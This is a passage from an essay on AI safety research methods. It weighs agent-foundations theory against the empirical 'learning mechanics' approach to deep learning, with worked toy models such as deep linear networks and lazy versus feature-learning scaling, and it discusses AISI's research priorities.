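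Wei Dai, who later defended decision theory as useful for safety, had stopped working on it by 2012, partly because it might help people build powerful AI sooner. This objection applies even if the theory helps engineers only incidentally. But it does assume that the theory helps them, so it and Dewey's objection can't both be right.

Rice and Manheim don't settle the dispute. The case for deconfusion is the hardest to test, because it requires no finished theory. If researchers spend ten years on a problem and feel less confused, they may understand agency better, or they may only have become familiar with their own models.

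### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair explains why he runs no experiments. He considers his work neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, whereas he wants to understand something real. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will happen as a result. In his view, they need to understand the information they already have.

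Altair models his approach on the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Altair also thinks he can't experiment on the powerful agents he wants to study, because they didn't yet exist when he wrote and would be too dangerous to create for that purpose.

One reader objected that the comparison with computation reflects a selection effect, since people remember the few elegant theories that proved useful and forget the rest. Intelligence may not have an elegant theory. Another reader noted that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and had nothing to do with building computers. This weakens Altair's comparison, although the theory did prove useful later.

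A stronger objection is that researchers can already study partial examples of agents, namely humans and AI models. If a theory of agency does not apply to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to apply to the first truly dangerous system. AI models have also become much more capable agents since Altair wrote. Some questions in the theory are also empirical, such as how closely people or neural networks resemble the agents in the theorems.

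Altair replied that he doesn't object to checking his work against reality. He constantly asks whether his assumptions match the world, and he hopes for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he didn't yet have a theory to test and thought it might take several more. Another commenter had already tested a prediction suggested by this kind of theory, that language models would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from a distribution like Solomonoff's without extra training. He found that they were, but called the evidence very loose.

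Theorists get some feedback without experiments. The counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about resampling showed that their proof was wrong, and the password game ruled out a family of guarantees. A case worked out by hand can also show that a definition doesn't capture what its author meant, for example because it counts a closed valve as a model. But theorists can't learn from any of this whether real systems satisfy their assumptions.

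This limit matters in Kosoy's own account of deep learning. She told Petillo that people know enough physics to answer the remaining questions by mathematics alone, at least in principle. She also described theorems showing that no algorithm can efficiently learn arbitrary data, even when a neural network could represent the right answer perfectly. Networks still learn from text, images and sound, so real data must share some property that helps them learn. She suspects this property has to do with how the world is made of parts, but nobody can yet state it mathematically, and experiments on networks are an obvious way to look for it.

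### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose building a theory from such experiments. They call it *learning mechanics* because they expect it to resemble physics. Researchers choose a network's architecture, data and training rule, and can record every weight at every step. But networks are difficult to analyze because they have so many interacting parts, so the theory would aim to predict overall quantities, such as the error on new data. Researchers would test these predictions by experiment.

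This approach also relies on toy models. One is the *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by several matrices of weights in turn and leaves out the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. The smallest example has two weights and computes $f(x)=w_2w_1x$. Suppose the correct answer is $sx$, where $s$ is the strength of some pattern in the data, and both weights start at the same small value. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, the product $u=w_1w_2$ changes at the rate

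$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

Since $u$ is a factor on the right-hand side, learning starts slowly and then speeds up. If $u$ starts at 0.001, the network is halfway to learning a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.0, but takes until time 3.5 to get halfway for a pattern of strength 1. With a single weight, it would be halfway at about time 0.7 for both. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns first, given suitable data and starting weights. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the toy model seems to capture something important about them.

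Another idealization gives a network infinitely many neurons in each layer, so that the behaviour of individual neurons averages out. In the first version theorists studied, each weight changed so little during training that they could solve the equations exactly. But the network's internal representations didn't change, so it never learned new features of its data, which is much of what makes real networks effective. Simon and colleagues report that this "lazy" model often overestimates how much data a network needs.

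The theorists kept the infinite width and changed how they scaled the network. The lazy model scales the final layer's weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. If they are scaled in proportion to $1/\text{width}$ instead, the other weights have to change more to compensate, and the network does learn features. A small experiment shows the same effect at finite width. Experimenters trained a network of 200 neurons to match the output of a network with three. Its neurons gathered around the directions of those three when its output was multiplied by 0.1, but hardly moved when it was multiplied by 30, although the error still fell.

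Starting from real systems therefore doesn't prevent theorists from assuming away the problem. The theorists noticed the mistake because they could compare the lazy model with networks that do learn features, but nobody can compare AIXI with a working superintelligence. The repair also fits Knuuttila and Morgan's account, since the theorists chose a different idealization instead of going back to finite networks. The lazy model is still useful because language models seem to behave much like it during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts them to particular tasks.

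For safety, the main weakness of learning mechanics is its focus on accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than guarantees about the worst case. A law could predict a network's average error to three decimal places without identifying the one input in a million that leads to a disaster. AISI warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can search for such inputs. The overall quantities in the theory also do not yet show what goal a network pursues.

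In its research agenda, AISI supports work from both starting points. It asks researchers to examine the assumptions behind existing models of training, and to list the common engineering practices that these models leave out, such as momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Researchers should then explain each practice or show that leaving it out makes no difference. Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the system's behaviour changes the data it learns from.

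AISI wants guarantees about ideal agents that also apply to systems able to run on real hardware. It asks for a computable version of Occam's razor that would let an agent learn and plan in a reasonable amount of time. Kosoy is looking for something similar, a prior broad enough to describe the real world but restricted enough for fast learning. To find one, she needs to know what makes real data learnable. Simon and colleagues don't know this either, and write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".
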